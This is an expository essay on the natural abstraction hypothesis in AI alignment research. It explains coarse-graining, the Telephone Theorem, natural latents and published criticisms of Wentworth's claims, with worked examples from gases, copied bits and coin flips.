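# Are abstractions features of the world? The argument from physical coarse-graining

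## Microstates, summaries and the claim at issue

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that which summaries of a complicated system are useful depends more on the physical world than on the observer. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), set it out in 2021. The main argument for it, drawn from physics, is that each part of the world interacts only with its neighbours, most of the detail in any one part is lost on the way to other parts, and only a few quantities, such as energy, get through. Philosophers have long debated the closely related question of whether categories like gold or tiger follow divisions that exist in nature ("natural kinds") or are human conventions.

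### One cubic centimetre of air

A cubic centimetre of air at 20 °C and one atmosphere contains about 2.5 × 10^19 molecules. This figure comes from the ideal gas law, which gives the number of molecules per unit volume as the pressure divided by the product of the absolute temperature and Boltzmann's constant, the conversion factor between temperature and energy. SciPython's *Number concentration from the ideal gas law*, a worked programming exercise, uses the same formula to get 2.69 × 10^25 molecules per cubic metre at 0 °C and one atmosphere. Even if each molecule were a featureless point, a full description of the gas would need three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10^20 numbers in all. The description would be out of date almost at once, because each molecule collides several billion times a second.

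Nobody who works with air uses such a description. Given the temperature, pressure, volume and composition, an engineer can work out how much the air weighs, how fast sound crosses it, how much heat will warm it by a degree and what pressure it will reach when a piston halves its volume. For nearly everything anyone measures about the air, the other 10^20 numbers would add nothing.

The choice of those few numbers may partly reflect what people are like. People are large and slow compared with molecules, and they built thermometers and pressure gauges to measure at their own scale. A creature that wanted to locate one particular oxygen molecule would get little help from either instrument. But the behavior of the gas also limits which numbers are useful for prediction. Suppose someone numbered the molecules and added up the leftward speeds of those with prime numbers. The sum would be as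 well defined as the temperature, but a millionth of a second later it would be useless for predicting anything. The dispute is over how tight this limit is, and whether anything like it holds outside gases.

### Terms

A system's microstate is its complete fine-grained state. For a tray of a hundred coins, this is the full list of which coins show heads, and there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists. A macrovariable is a quantity computed from the microstate that keeps little of its detail, such as the number of heads, which has only 101 possible values. Coarse-graining means grouping microstates and describing the system only by the group it is in. Grouping the lists by number of heads produces groups of very unequal size, since only one list has no heads and about 10^29 have exactly fifty. The same lists can be grouped in vastly many other ways, and nothing in the definition of coarse-graining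 makes one grouping better than another.

A conserved quantity is one that the dynamics leaves unchanged. When two molecules in an isolated box collide, one gains exactly the energy that the other loses, so collisions don't change the total. Scale separation is a large difference in size or speed between the fine detail and the behaviour being described. In the cubic centimetre of air, neighbouring molecules are about 3.4 nanometres apart, so the box is about three million times wider than the distance between them.

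The remaining terms concern what one variable tells you about another. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one of them tells you, on average, about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

*Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, one of Wentworth's later posts, gives an example in which someone flips two coins in secret and reports only that they matched. You still know nothing about either coin alone, but if you saw one, you would know the other. The two remaining outcomes each have probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the coins were independent, so the mutual information between them is log₂ 2, or one bit.

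Two variables, X and Y, are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if once you know Z, you can learn nothing more about one from the other. That is, P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z) P(Y|Z). For example, the readings of two thermometers in the same room rise and fall together, but once you know the room's temperature, you can't use the error in one reading to predict the error in the other.

Here, a summary of one part of a system, X, is a function f that keeps everything in X relevant to predicting another part, Y, so that P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X)). X is trivially a summary of itself, so the important question is how small f(X) can be.

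### The hypothesis and its history

Wentworth came to the subject partly from biology. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, he described biologists who talk about the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but model it as a dynamical system with no goals. He wanted a way to get from one description to the other. An early series of posts, *Abstraction 2020*, aimed to develop a theory of abstraction for "embedded" agents, which are part of the world they reason about.

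His 2020 posts illustrate abstraction in two ways. *Public Static* describes it as throwing out information while keeping some of the predictions. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, power lines and building facades but can still be used to answer questions about distance. *Why is abstraction useful?*, published a few months earlier, uses the example of a computer. Someone who types "4+3" can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because a few microns from the arithmetic circuit they matter only through the numbers they encode. What a map can leave out depends on who will use it, whereas what a voltage affects a few microns away seems to be a matter of physics. The natural abstraction hypothesis relies on physical distance, as the computer example does.

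Wentworth (2021) stated the hypothesis in full as two claims in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, published that April. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems the information relevant "far away" has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, and that these low-dimensional summaries are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by ...". The second is that these abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same ones. He considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and hoped eventually to build a kind of thermometer for abstractions that anyone could point at an environment to read off the concepts in it.

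His examples are mostly mechanical. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but you need only one number, its angle of rotation, to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. A resistor reduces to the rule V = IR because, given that summary, its molecular motions are independent of those in a far-off part of the circuit. In the AXRP interview, he picked up his water bottle and counted about six numbers for its position and orientation, plus a few more for the lid.

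Wentworth returns most often to the example of a gas, where he also explains why the summary is short. He models the molecules as billiard balls bouncing in a box without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's path. An error of one nanometre that doubled at every collision would pass a centimetre after 24 of them, so any measurement of the starting positions with finite precision soon becomes useless. Collisions only transfer energy between the balls, so an error in the total energy doesn't grow. If you are one per cent wrong about the total today, you will be one per cent wrong tomorrow. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay constant. Wentworth concludes in *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* that even a superintelligence would make the same predictions about the gas as a human scientist, insofar as the billiard-ball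 model is a good one.

That argument is strong for billiard balls, but it gives much less support to the word "exactly" in the 2021 statement, which also covers trees and cars. Wentworth's own later version is looser. In the 2022 interview, his first claim was that many different minds, under selection pressure in this world, will converge on roughly the same abstractions. He now called it "an obvious next guess" that humans mostly use those same abstractions. Third, he used information at a distance to explain where the abstractions come from, and he said that his mathematics dealt with this third part. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked which minds counted, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address the question.

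Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in 2023, after checking their reading of it with Wentworth, and divided it in the same way. Their Universality Hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. Their Redundant Information Hypothesis is a separate claim about mathematical form, that natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system each carry. The idea comes from Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, which again uses a gear as its example. You can estimate the gear's rotation speed from any small patch of metal and then use the speed to predict how all the other patches are moving, but the velocity of a single atom is no use for either purpose.

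Either claim could be true without the other, and Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the gap with a gear. Its rotation speed ω and its temperature T are both redundant in this sense, and so is the product ω^α T^β for any powers α and β. These products form a continuous family of quantities that all pass the mathematical test, but nobody uses any of them except ω and T themselves, so something beyond redundancy has to explain why people use only those two.

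Wentworth thinks that natural abstractions come in a roughly discrete set. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" (good low-dimensional summaries exist) from a "unique" one (each phenomenon has only one natural set of them), and thought that competing scientific schools counted against uniqueness. Wentworth argued there that values affect which abstractions a mind picks up but not which ones are available. In his view, an alien indifferent to everything on the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree, but no mind would have a natural concept arbitrarily close to "tree" and yet different from it. This is a substantive prediction, and as the gear example shows, it does not follow from redundancy alone.

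Opinions of the programme vary. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Nate Soares credited Wentworth with good intuitions but was unimpressed by the technical ideas. Work has continued on a small scale, and *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that it involves one to ten full-time researchers. It lists results including a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell on "natural latents", variables meant to be stable across observers who divide up the world differently.

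### Three meanings of "a feature of the world"

One of Wentworth's readers worried that a researcher who builds both a simulated world and a simulated perceiver might find his own concepts in the output. Wentworth answered that information at a distance is a feature of the universe more than of any observer, just as energy conservation is. He argued that aliens with a radically different theory of physics would still have energy conservation somewhere in their predictions, perhaps only implicitly, or those predictions would be wrong.

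Whether he is right depends on what "feature of the world" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

A summary is choice-relative if the dynamics determine it once someone has chosen which variables describe the system and how far ahead in time, or how far away in space, the predictions should reach. If you want to predict the air in a sealed, insulated room one second from now, the draughts in the room matter. For tomorrow's air, only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume matter. If the walls let heat through and you want to predict next month's air, even today's energy doesn't matter, because by then the air will have settled to the temperature outside. These are all facts about the air that wishing can't change, but they answer different questions.

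A summary is choice-free if the dynamics fix it with no such selection of variables, distances or boundaries. Energy conservation looks like a good candidate. Information at a distance is a harder case, because someone has to specify what is distant from what. Wentworth does this mathematically with nested layers, each of which screens off what is inside it from what is outside. On AXRP, Filan asked about a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn in different directions may yield different abstractions, though he also has versions of the theory that don't use layers.

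The claim also depends on what counts as one system. Wentworth wrote in his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". Many chunks would not work, such as Filan's example of an object made up of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a bit of somebody's hat. If people pick the chunks, a claim that abstractions don't depend on human choice needs a further argument that the world singles out the right chunks. Wentworth believes that the local structure of physics provides one.

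Finally, a summary is convergent if most observers arrive at it in practice. This is the sense that matters for the Universality Hypothesis, and whether a summary meets it depends partly on what observers can measure, what they care about and how they learn.

An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others. The billiard-ball argument shows that energy is the right summary given positions, velocities and a long wait, which makes energy a choice-relative summary. To show that it is choice-free, one would have to show that every reasonable description of the system and every reasonable distance give the same summary. Even a choice-free summary might not be convergent. For example, people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, even if physics supports a choice-free summary of snow.

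Observers can also share an environment and a task and still use different concepts. Another reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, drawing on a 1995 study by Edwin Hutchins. The navigators steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist, and the navigators had great trouble with bird's-eye maps. Wentworth could fairly reply that the anthropologists eventually understood the method, so the concept was available to them. But in 2021 he claimed that observers will learn to use the same concepts, which is a stronger form of convergence than being able to learn them if they had to.

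The reverse inference is no safer. Babies learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. By Wentworth's rough count on AXRP, there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, so a child working by elimination would need something like 2^1,000,000 examples. The child must therefore start with strong expectations about what sort of thing a word can refer to. Those expectations may reflect structure in the world that any learner would find, or they may come from the kind of brain the child shares with its parents. We cannot tell which from agreement among humans.

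## From local interactions to summaries no observer chose

If physics picks out energy as the summary of a gas, an argument should lead from the physics to the summary without mentioning an observer until its last line. Wentworth's writings contain such an argument, in six steps:

1. Interactions are local, so one part of the world can influence a distant part only through many layers in between.
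2. No layer can hold more information about the source than the layer before it.
3. Over many layers, any information that the layers do not pass on almost perfectly disappears.
4. Only deterministic constraints, meaning quantities that take the same value in one layer and in the next, can carry information perfectly.
5. Our world has few such quantities.
6. Every distant observer therefore has the same few quantities to work with.

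Wentworth has a theorem for the step from layers to deterministic constraints. The argument also relies on two empirical claims, that interactions are local and that few quantities survive.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off what lies inside it from what lies outside, so once you know their values, learning about the inside doesn't improve your predictions about the outside. Wentworth's example is a box that someone closes and later opens. The contents can affect the rest of the world only through the walls or through the contents' state when the box is closed and when it is opened. The blanket therefore consists of the walls and the contents at those two moments.

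A blanket has to include everything that crosses it. If a wire runs through the wall and the list of wall variables omits the wire's current, the list is not a blanket and the theorem does not apply.

The argument uses a series of blankets, one around another. Suppose you want to work out how hot a toaster is from a thermometer across the kitchen. Call the state of the toaster M₀ and the states of successive shells of air around it M₁, M₂ and so on. The toaster affects the second shell only by way of the first, so the shells form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each member depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor:

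M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

Unpredictable draughts cause a loss of information. The outer shells are also cooler than the toaster, but that alone loses no information, because you can correct for a predictable drop in temperature.

### Copying one bit

The simplest chain of this kind passes on a single bit. Someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, and each person in a line copies the previous person's record, getting it wrong 10% of the time. The nth copy matches the coin with probability p = (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, so it carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about the coin.

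| Copies made | Bits left with 10% errors | Bits left with exact copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 1 |

After ten copies, the record is right 55.4% of the time, not much better than guessing. Each further copy removes about 36% of the remaining information.

A lower error rate only postpones the loss. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the record still carries 0.92 bits after ten copies, but only 0.013 after a thousand. Some of the information can survive if the copying keeps improving. If the first copyist errs 10% of the time, the second 1%, the third 0.1% and so on, about half a bit remains no matter how many copies follow.

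### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth named his theorem after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line. By the end the words are usually unrecognisable, but you may still be able to guess the message's length, because players pass that on fairly reliably.

Let M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … be a Markov chain in which M₁ carries a finite amount of information about M₀. For each layer, define

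fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ),

which is the list of probabilities that someone who saw only layer n would assign to the possible states of the source. This list is a summary in the sense defined earlier, since it keeps everything in Mₙ that is relevant to M₀. According to the theorem, fₙ(Mₙ) settles towards a limit as n grows, so that far enough out, one layer supports almost the same predictions about the source as the next.

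The proof starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot add information about its source. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) therefore never rises as n increases. Because it also can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit, so the loss from each layer to the next must shrink towards zero.

The loss between layers n and n+1 equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), which is how much layer n could still tell you about the source if you already knew layer n+1. When this is close to zero, adding layer n to what you know barely changes your prediction. But a prediction from both layers is the same as a prediction from layer n alone, because layer n screens off layer n+1 from the source. The predictions from the two layers must therefore nearly agree:

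P(M₀ | Mₙ) ≈ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁).

Small changes could still add up over many layers. Chan, Lang and Jenner, who wrote out the full proof, rule this out by comparing layer n with every later layer at once. Beyond some point, the total loss still to come is as small as you like, so the predictions can barely change.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a short technical note, proves an exact version of the theorem for variables with finitely many values. Two successive layers carry equal information about the source if and only if some deterministic constraint fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) holds with probability 1 and the shared value carries all the information either layer has about the source. For the exactly copied bit, the shared value is the bit itself. For the badly copied bit, the predictions also converge, but to fifty-fifty whatever the last record is, so the limit carries no information.

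Wentworth found the exact version first but put it aside because he wanted results about probabilistic systems, and this one seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. As he recounts in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he returned to it two and a half months later, when he noticed that mutual information must level off across nested blankets. He hoped it would make abstractions easier to compute. A table of the probability of every combination of states for 100 small patches of wood in a chair, with ten possible states per patch, needs 10^100 entries. Looking instead for a quantity that two chunks of the chair have in common means solving equations, which is often hard but doesn't require the table.

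### A gas and a piece of string

For a gas in a sealed, insulated box, the layers can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Each snapshot is a Markov blanket between past and future, because the past affects the future only through the present. As with the billiard balls, the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same from one snapshot to the next. If these are the only constraints, they are also all you can learn about the gas now from a snapshot from the distant past. Temperature, density and pressure, which Wentworth writes would serve equally well, carry slightly less information, because in an ideal gas any two of them fix the third, and none of them gives the size of the box.

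Anyone who found another constraint would have to add it to the list. For example, the walls of a perfectly smooth round drum can't exert a twisting force about its axis, so a gas that starts out swirling inside keeps its angular momentum about that axis. A long-range prediction has to include that angular momentum.

Physicists have used this recipe for more than a century. The "ensembles" of J. Willard Gibbs, a founder of statistical mechanics, assign probabilities to microstates using conserved quantities such as energy and particle number. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth treats their success as evidence for his view. He notes that Gibbs's method deals with distance in time, whereas the Telephone Theorem covers any direction in which you can draw layers.

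Information can also last without an exact conservation law, as Wentworth showed with pieces of string. Suppose we cut two new strings to match the length of an original and throw the original away, then do the same with each new string, and so on. Each cut adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of, say, one millimetre. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, each with n accumulated errors, so a string's typical deviation from the original is √n millimetres, or one centimetre after 100 rounds.

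The average length of all the strings does much better. The errors from the first round partly cancel over two strings, those from the second round over four, and those from the third over eight. The variance of the average is therefore

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

square millimetres, which never exceeds one. However many rounds you go through, the average still gives the original length to within about a millimetre.

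No constraint in this process ever holds exactly. The average typically changes by 0.02 millimetres between rounds 10 and 11, and the gap after round 21 is below a thousandth of a millimetre, but it never reaches zero. In *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to their review, Chan, Lang and Jenner warn that readers easily miss this. Information can get through even when the probability that two successive layers agree exactly is zero at every layer. Wentworth discussed this possibility at length when he published the theorem, but he left it out of his later summary, that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run".

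Wentworth suspects that every constraint that holds only in the limit is some kind of average. This can't be quite right as pure mathematics, because the line of increasingly careful copyists preserves half a bit without any averaging. But something has to make the copyists more careful, and in a physical system that could plausibly be averaging over a growing number of independent copies.

### Locality and loss

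Locality is the safest of the premises. One reader objected that starlight seems to cross light years in a single step. Wentworth replied that the light passes through many layers of nearly empty space that each preserve it almost perfectly, and that a photograph of the star likewise has to survive every year until someone looks at it. He is right, but it follows that distance erases information only when there is noise along the way.

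Chan, Lang and Jenner list noise and chaos alongside locality as the mechanisms supposed to erase most information. Chaos is the rapid growth of small errors, as with the billiard balls. Wentworth had hoped to calculate which information chaos erases by using linear approximations on one small region of a system's possible states at a time. This failed because a chaotic system leaves any such region and later returns close to where it started, and studying the region doesn't show what happens in between.

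But chaos on its own doesn't destroy information. Under classical mechanics, the exact positions and velocities of the molecules now determine where they were an hour ago. Every snapshot of an undisturbed gas therefore contains all the information in the first. The Telephone Theorem still holds, but the summary that survives is the entire microstate.

To get the short list, you need some source of randomness for the chaos to amplify. Wentworth appeals to quantum uncertainty. Small disturbances from outside the box would also work if they didn't change the energy of the gas. Jostling by warm walls would soon erase the molecules' starting positions, but it would also let the energy drift. So the gas argument depends on noise that scrambles nearly everything but leaves the energy unchanged. That is a good approximation for a well-insulated box over a reasonable time, but it is an extra assumption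 about the box and does not follow from locality.

### How far is far enough?

The Telephone Theorem describes what happens as the number of layers grows without bound. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that most interesting abstractions apply at finite distances, since even a gear's rotation is an irrelevant detail in another galaxy. Soares went further, complaining that the theorem offered nothing for finite cases and that its conclusion in the infinite case was not the limit of anything sensible about finite ones. He had run into a similar problem with another of Wentworth's theorems, about information that many variables share. It required infinitely many variables, but Soares wanted to understand concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows.

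This seems too harsh as a criticism of the Telephone Theorem. The proof contains a finite result that the information lost between two layers equals the average gap, in bits, between the predictions they support. The losses also can't add up to more than the information in the source. If the source holds 100 bits and there are 10,000 layers, at most 1,000 of those layers can lose a tenth of a bit or more.

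Wentworth has a newer version of the theorem that relies on the same kind of limit on information loss but doesn't need a chain. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* sketches the argument, which starts with n variables that together carry information about some target and removes them one at a time. The total information lost about the target can't exceed its entropy (the average number of bits needed to specify it), so at least one removal must lose no more than 1/n of that entropy. At that point the remaining variables are nearly redundant, and dropping any one of them would lose almost nothing about the target. The hope is that interesting abstractions appear at such points.

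These finite results don't tell you how far a given piece of information will travel. One reader suggested measuring that distance, in orders of magnitude, instead of asking whether information lasts forever. This would suit most things people have concepts for. If a bit is copied at each step with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the copy is very reliable after ten steps and nearly useless after a thousand. In the infinite limit, it just counts as lost. Wentworth agreed with Chan, Lang and Jenner that the theory needs to work at finite distances, and said he had been focusing on the problem for a couple of months.

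### Are the survivors few?

The theorem does not limit how much information survives. If a line of people copies a hundred thousand bits exactly, all of them satisfy deterministic constraints, and the "summary" is as long as the original. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* notes that the theorem holds even in chains that preserve all their information over infinite distances.

This matters because the hypothesis is about low-dimensional summaries. After proving the theorem, Wentworth wrote that the low-dimensional claim was "now basically proven", apart from loose ends that included the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but replied that the theorems had not addressed low dimension. Wentworth conceded the point, saying that he had been "a bit overexcited" and that intuitions from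 physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied low dimension, which was "arguably not true in general at all."

There are counterexamples within physics. When two balls of equal mass collide head-on without losing energy, they swap velocities. If a thousand such balls move along a straight track between two walls, the same thousand speeds persist forever, passing from ball to ball. In a three-dimensional box, glancing collisions would soon mix the speeds, and of that detail only the total energy would last. Physicists call a system integrable if, like the balls on the track, it has about as many independent conserved quantities as moving parts.

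Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss built something close to this with real atoms, described in *A quantum Newton's cradle* (2006). They confined ultracold rubidium atoms to narrow tubes, so that they could move only along a line, and set them swinging back and forth through one another. After thousands of collisions, the atoms' velocities had not noticeably settled into the distribution expected of an ordinary gas. To predict how the atoms would be moving, you would have needed to know much more about how they started than their number and total energy.

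Integrable systems are unusual, and small changes tend to spoil them. If the balls on the track have different masses, for example, they no longer swap velocities. So large systems whose parts interact strongly in three dimensions usually have few exact conserved quantities. But this is a fact about that class of systems, and locality can't be the reason for it, because balls of equal mass on the track also interact only with their neighbours and have many conserved quantities.

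Solid objects are a more common problem. A printed novel might contain half a million characters, and nearly all of them will be the same next year, so a friend who reads it then will receive far more than a dozen numbers from today's copy. The text will be gone in a million years, so the infinite limit does give the expected short list, but nobody's concept of a novel depends on what is left by then.

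The case for "few" therefore has to come from observation. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gives the example of a sled whose speed could be affected by billions of variables, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them can get a consistent speed. He thinks the same holds in every domain of science. This is evidence, but it comes from a favourable sample, since sciences tend to flourish where a handful of variables is enough. The experimenter also chose in advance to measure only the sled's speed.

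Wentworth also has some numerical evidence. In an example from his Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he split the covariance (a measure of how quantities vary together) into independent directions. The strengths of the first four were about 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001. The first is nearly 5,000 times the second, so one number would capture almost all of the shared variation. But covariance detects only linear relationships, and Wentworth later found that linear methods failed on chaotic systems, which are the kind the gas argument is about.

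### The charge of overselling

Soares shared Wentworth's ambition and had tried a different route to it. He was frustrated that Wentworth would make a large claim in English and say he had mathematics to support it, when the mathematics was only suggestive. One of his examples was Wentworth's statement, in the original account of the Telephone Theorem, that the theorems "show" that the summaries people use are estimates of deterministic constraints. Soares could not trace that statement to anything in the proofs, and he asked Wentworth to be more careful.

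Wentworth replied that he and Soares had talked when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, partly because of Soares's input. He admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, but he doubted that this fully explained their different impressions. Another acquaintance, who asked about his progress every month or two, said he had never felt misled and that Wentworth had always described the mathematics as tentative.

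Soares was right about the sentence he picked out. The proof applies to any Markov chain and contains no premise about people or their concepts. To draw a conclusion about the summaries people use, Wentworth also needs the claim that human concepts mostly summarise information relevant at a distance. He believes this, but the theorem doesn't support it.

### What distant observers have in common

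If only a few quantities survive in some system, an observer who relies on the outer layers can know no more about the source than those quantities reveal, however clever the observer is. This part of the conclusion is solid, and it doesn't depend on the observer's interests or senses.

It is an upper limit, though, and observers can use less. One of Wentworth's readers remarked that every point in his field of vision is information that has arrived from a distance, yet his mental model of the world contains far less information. Something other than distance must account for the rest of the reduction. Wentworth pictures all the natural abstractions in an environment fitting into one "global ontology", with each agent using estimates of some subset of it, so two agents could draw on the same ontology and share very few concepts.

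The theorem also leaves open how an observer represents the information that survives. Any reversible recoding of a deterministic constraint is an equally good constraint. One observer might keep track of the energy and the number of molecules in a gas, and another the energy per molecule and the total energy. They would have the same information, and either could easily work out the other's numbers. But Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that some recodings are practically impossible to undo. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, and a message scrambled by a reversible function of this kind still has maximal mutual information with the original. Two observers could therefore hold identical information about a system without either being able to use the other's version. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and said he had been working mainly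 on the problem of representation for the past month.

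## When two observers must share a summary: natural latents

Two people can agree on every prediction about a system and still explain it with different hidden quantities. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in the 1970s that whole scientific theories can differ in this way. The same problem arises in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain test scores by a few unobserved factors, such as verbal ability. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats factor analysis as a minimal model of how a system can learn hidden variables. The values of the factors remain partly undetermined even when the analyst knows how many factors there are and has fixed the direction of their axes.

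Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an observer can be sure of escaping this problem, which means her hidden variable must be a function of another observer's, whatever hidden variable the other uses. Their answer needs only two parts of a system. It involves no chain of layers and no infinite distance, so the objection that the Telephone Theorem holds only in the limit doesn't apply to it.

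### Mediation and redundancy

Two observers, Alice and Bob, each model a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the air at either end of a room. They assign the same probability to every combination of states of the two parts. Each model also includes a latent, or unobserved variable, which is Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob.

Wentworth and Lorell require each latent to account for all the dependence between the two parts. This condition, called mediation, means that the parts are independent given the latent. Formally, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0, where I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the information, in bits, that the parts still share once you know Λ. The approximate version allows an error of up to ε bits, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε.

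Redundancy means that you can compute the latent from either part alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits you would still need to specify Λ after seeing X₁. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, you can learn a bike's colour from any small patch of its frame in a photograph.

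Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ is a perfect mediator, because once you know everything about the air at the left end of the room, you can learn nothing more about it from the right end. But X₁ isn't redundant, because you can't work out the whole state of the left-hand air from the right-hand air. A constant, such as the number 7, is perfectly redundant but mediates nothing. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions over the chosen parts.

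The bias of a die comes close to being a natural latent. Once you know the bias, you learn nothing about one set of rolls from another. You can estimate the bias well from any large set of rolls but not from a single roll, so it matters how you group them. The error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell treat 1,000 rolls as two parts of 500. According to *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, redundancy over two or three parts is enough to show that two observers' latents match, so the argument doesn't require every roll to reveal the bias.

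### A mediator determines anything redundant

The first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

In the exact case, knowing Λ tells you Λ′. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂. You can compute Λ′ from either part, so given Λ, it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value.

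In the approximate case the errors add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

To see why, suppose you know Λ and then look at X₁. At most H(Λ′ | X₁) bits of Λ′ remain unknown. What you learned about Λ′ from X₁ is either information that X₁ shares with X₂, which the mediation error limits, or information that is missing from X₂, which the other redundancy error limits.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it. It is also the largest redundant variable. If two observers use natural latents over the same parts, each can work out the other's.

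Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000, and notes the median of each batch, which is whether most flips were heads. The two medians nearly always agree. Someone who saw only the second batch would be missing, on average, 0.058 bits about the median of the first, and nearly all of that comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, so the theorem's bound is just twice this redundancy error. Someone who knows the bias is therefore missing at most 0.12 bits about the median.

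They leave the reader to show that the bound can be tighter. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Calculating the bounded quantity directly gives about 0.041 bits.

In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, "approximately determined" means only that the remaining entropy, measured in missing bits, is near zero. A footnote leaves open whether some function then gives the right value with high probability. Such a function does exist for a variable with discrete values. By a standard inequality, the chance that your best guess is wrong is at most half the number of missing bits, so at 0.058 bits you would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

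The median is not a natural latent, though. You can work out the median from the coin's bias, but you can't recover the bias from the median. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information about the coin, and the median accounts for only 0.9 of them.

### Only a natural latent guarantees translation

In the second theorem, all Alice knows about Bob is that his latent mediates and that his predictions match hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be certain her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural.

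The "if" half is the first theorem again. For the "only if" half, X₁ and X₂ are each perfect mediators, so Bob could be using either one as his latent. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Both of those choices would be strange. In the room, Bob would treat the complete microstate of the air at one end as his hidden variable. He could not do that if his memory were limited, and then some of Alice's other variables might also be safe. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming that their conditions are the most general "absent further constraints".

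Redundancy alone is enough for Bob to recover a variable, so "is the room above 20 °C?" will translate even though it explains very little. Alice also needs mediation if a single variable is to capture everything the two parts have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell hope to apply the result to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that account for every connection between those parts. Any natural latents in the old theory must then be functions of the new latents. A physicist could in principle check today which of her concepts will carry over to a new theory, provided that the new theory makes the same predictions about those two parts.

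### When a natural latent exists

Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. One exists precisely when both redundancy and mediation hold. Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, which is a deterministic constraint between the parts. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given this shared value.

A reader commenting on *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, gave an example with two strings of 2k random bits. The first k bits are the same in both strings, and the remaining bits are unrelated. The shared first half is an exact natural latent, even though each string also has k bits of its own.

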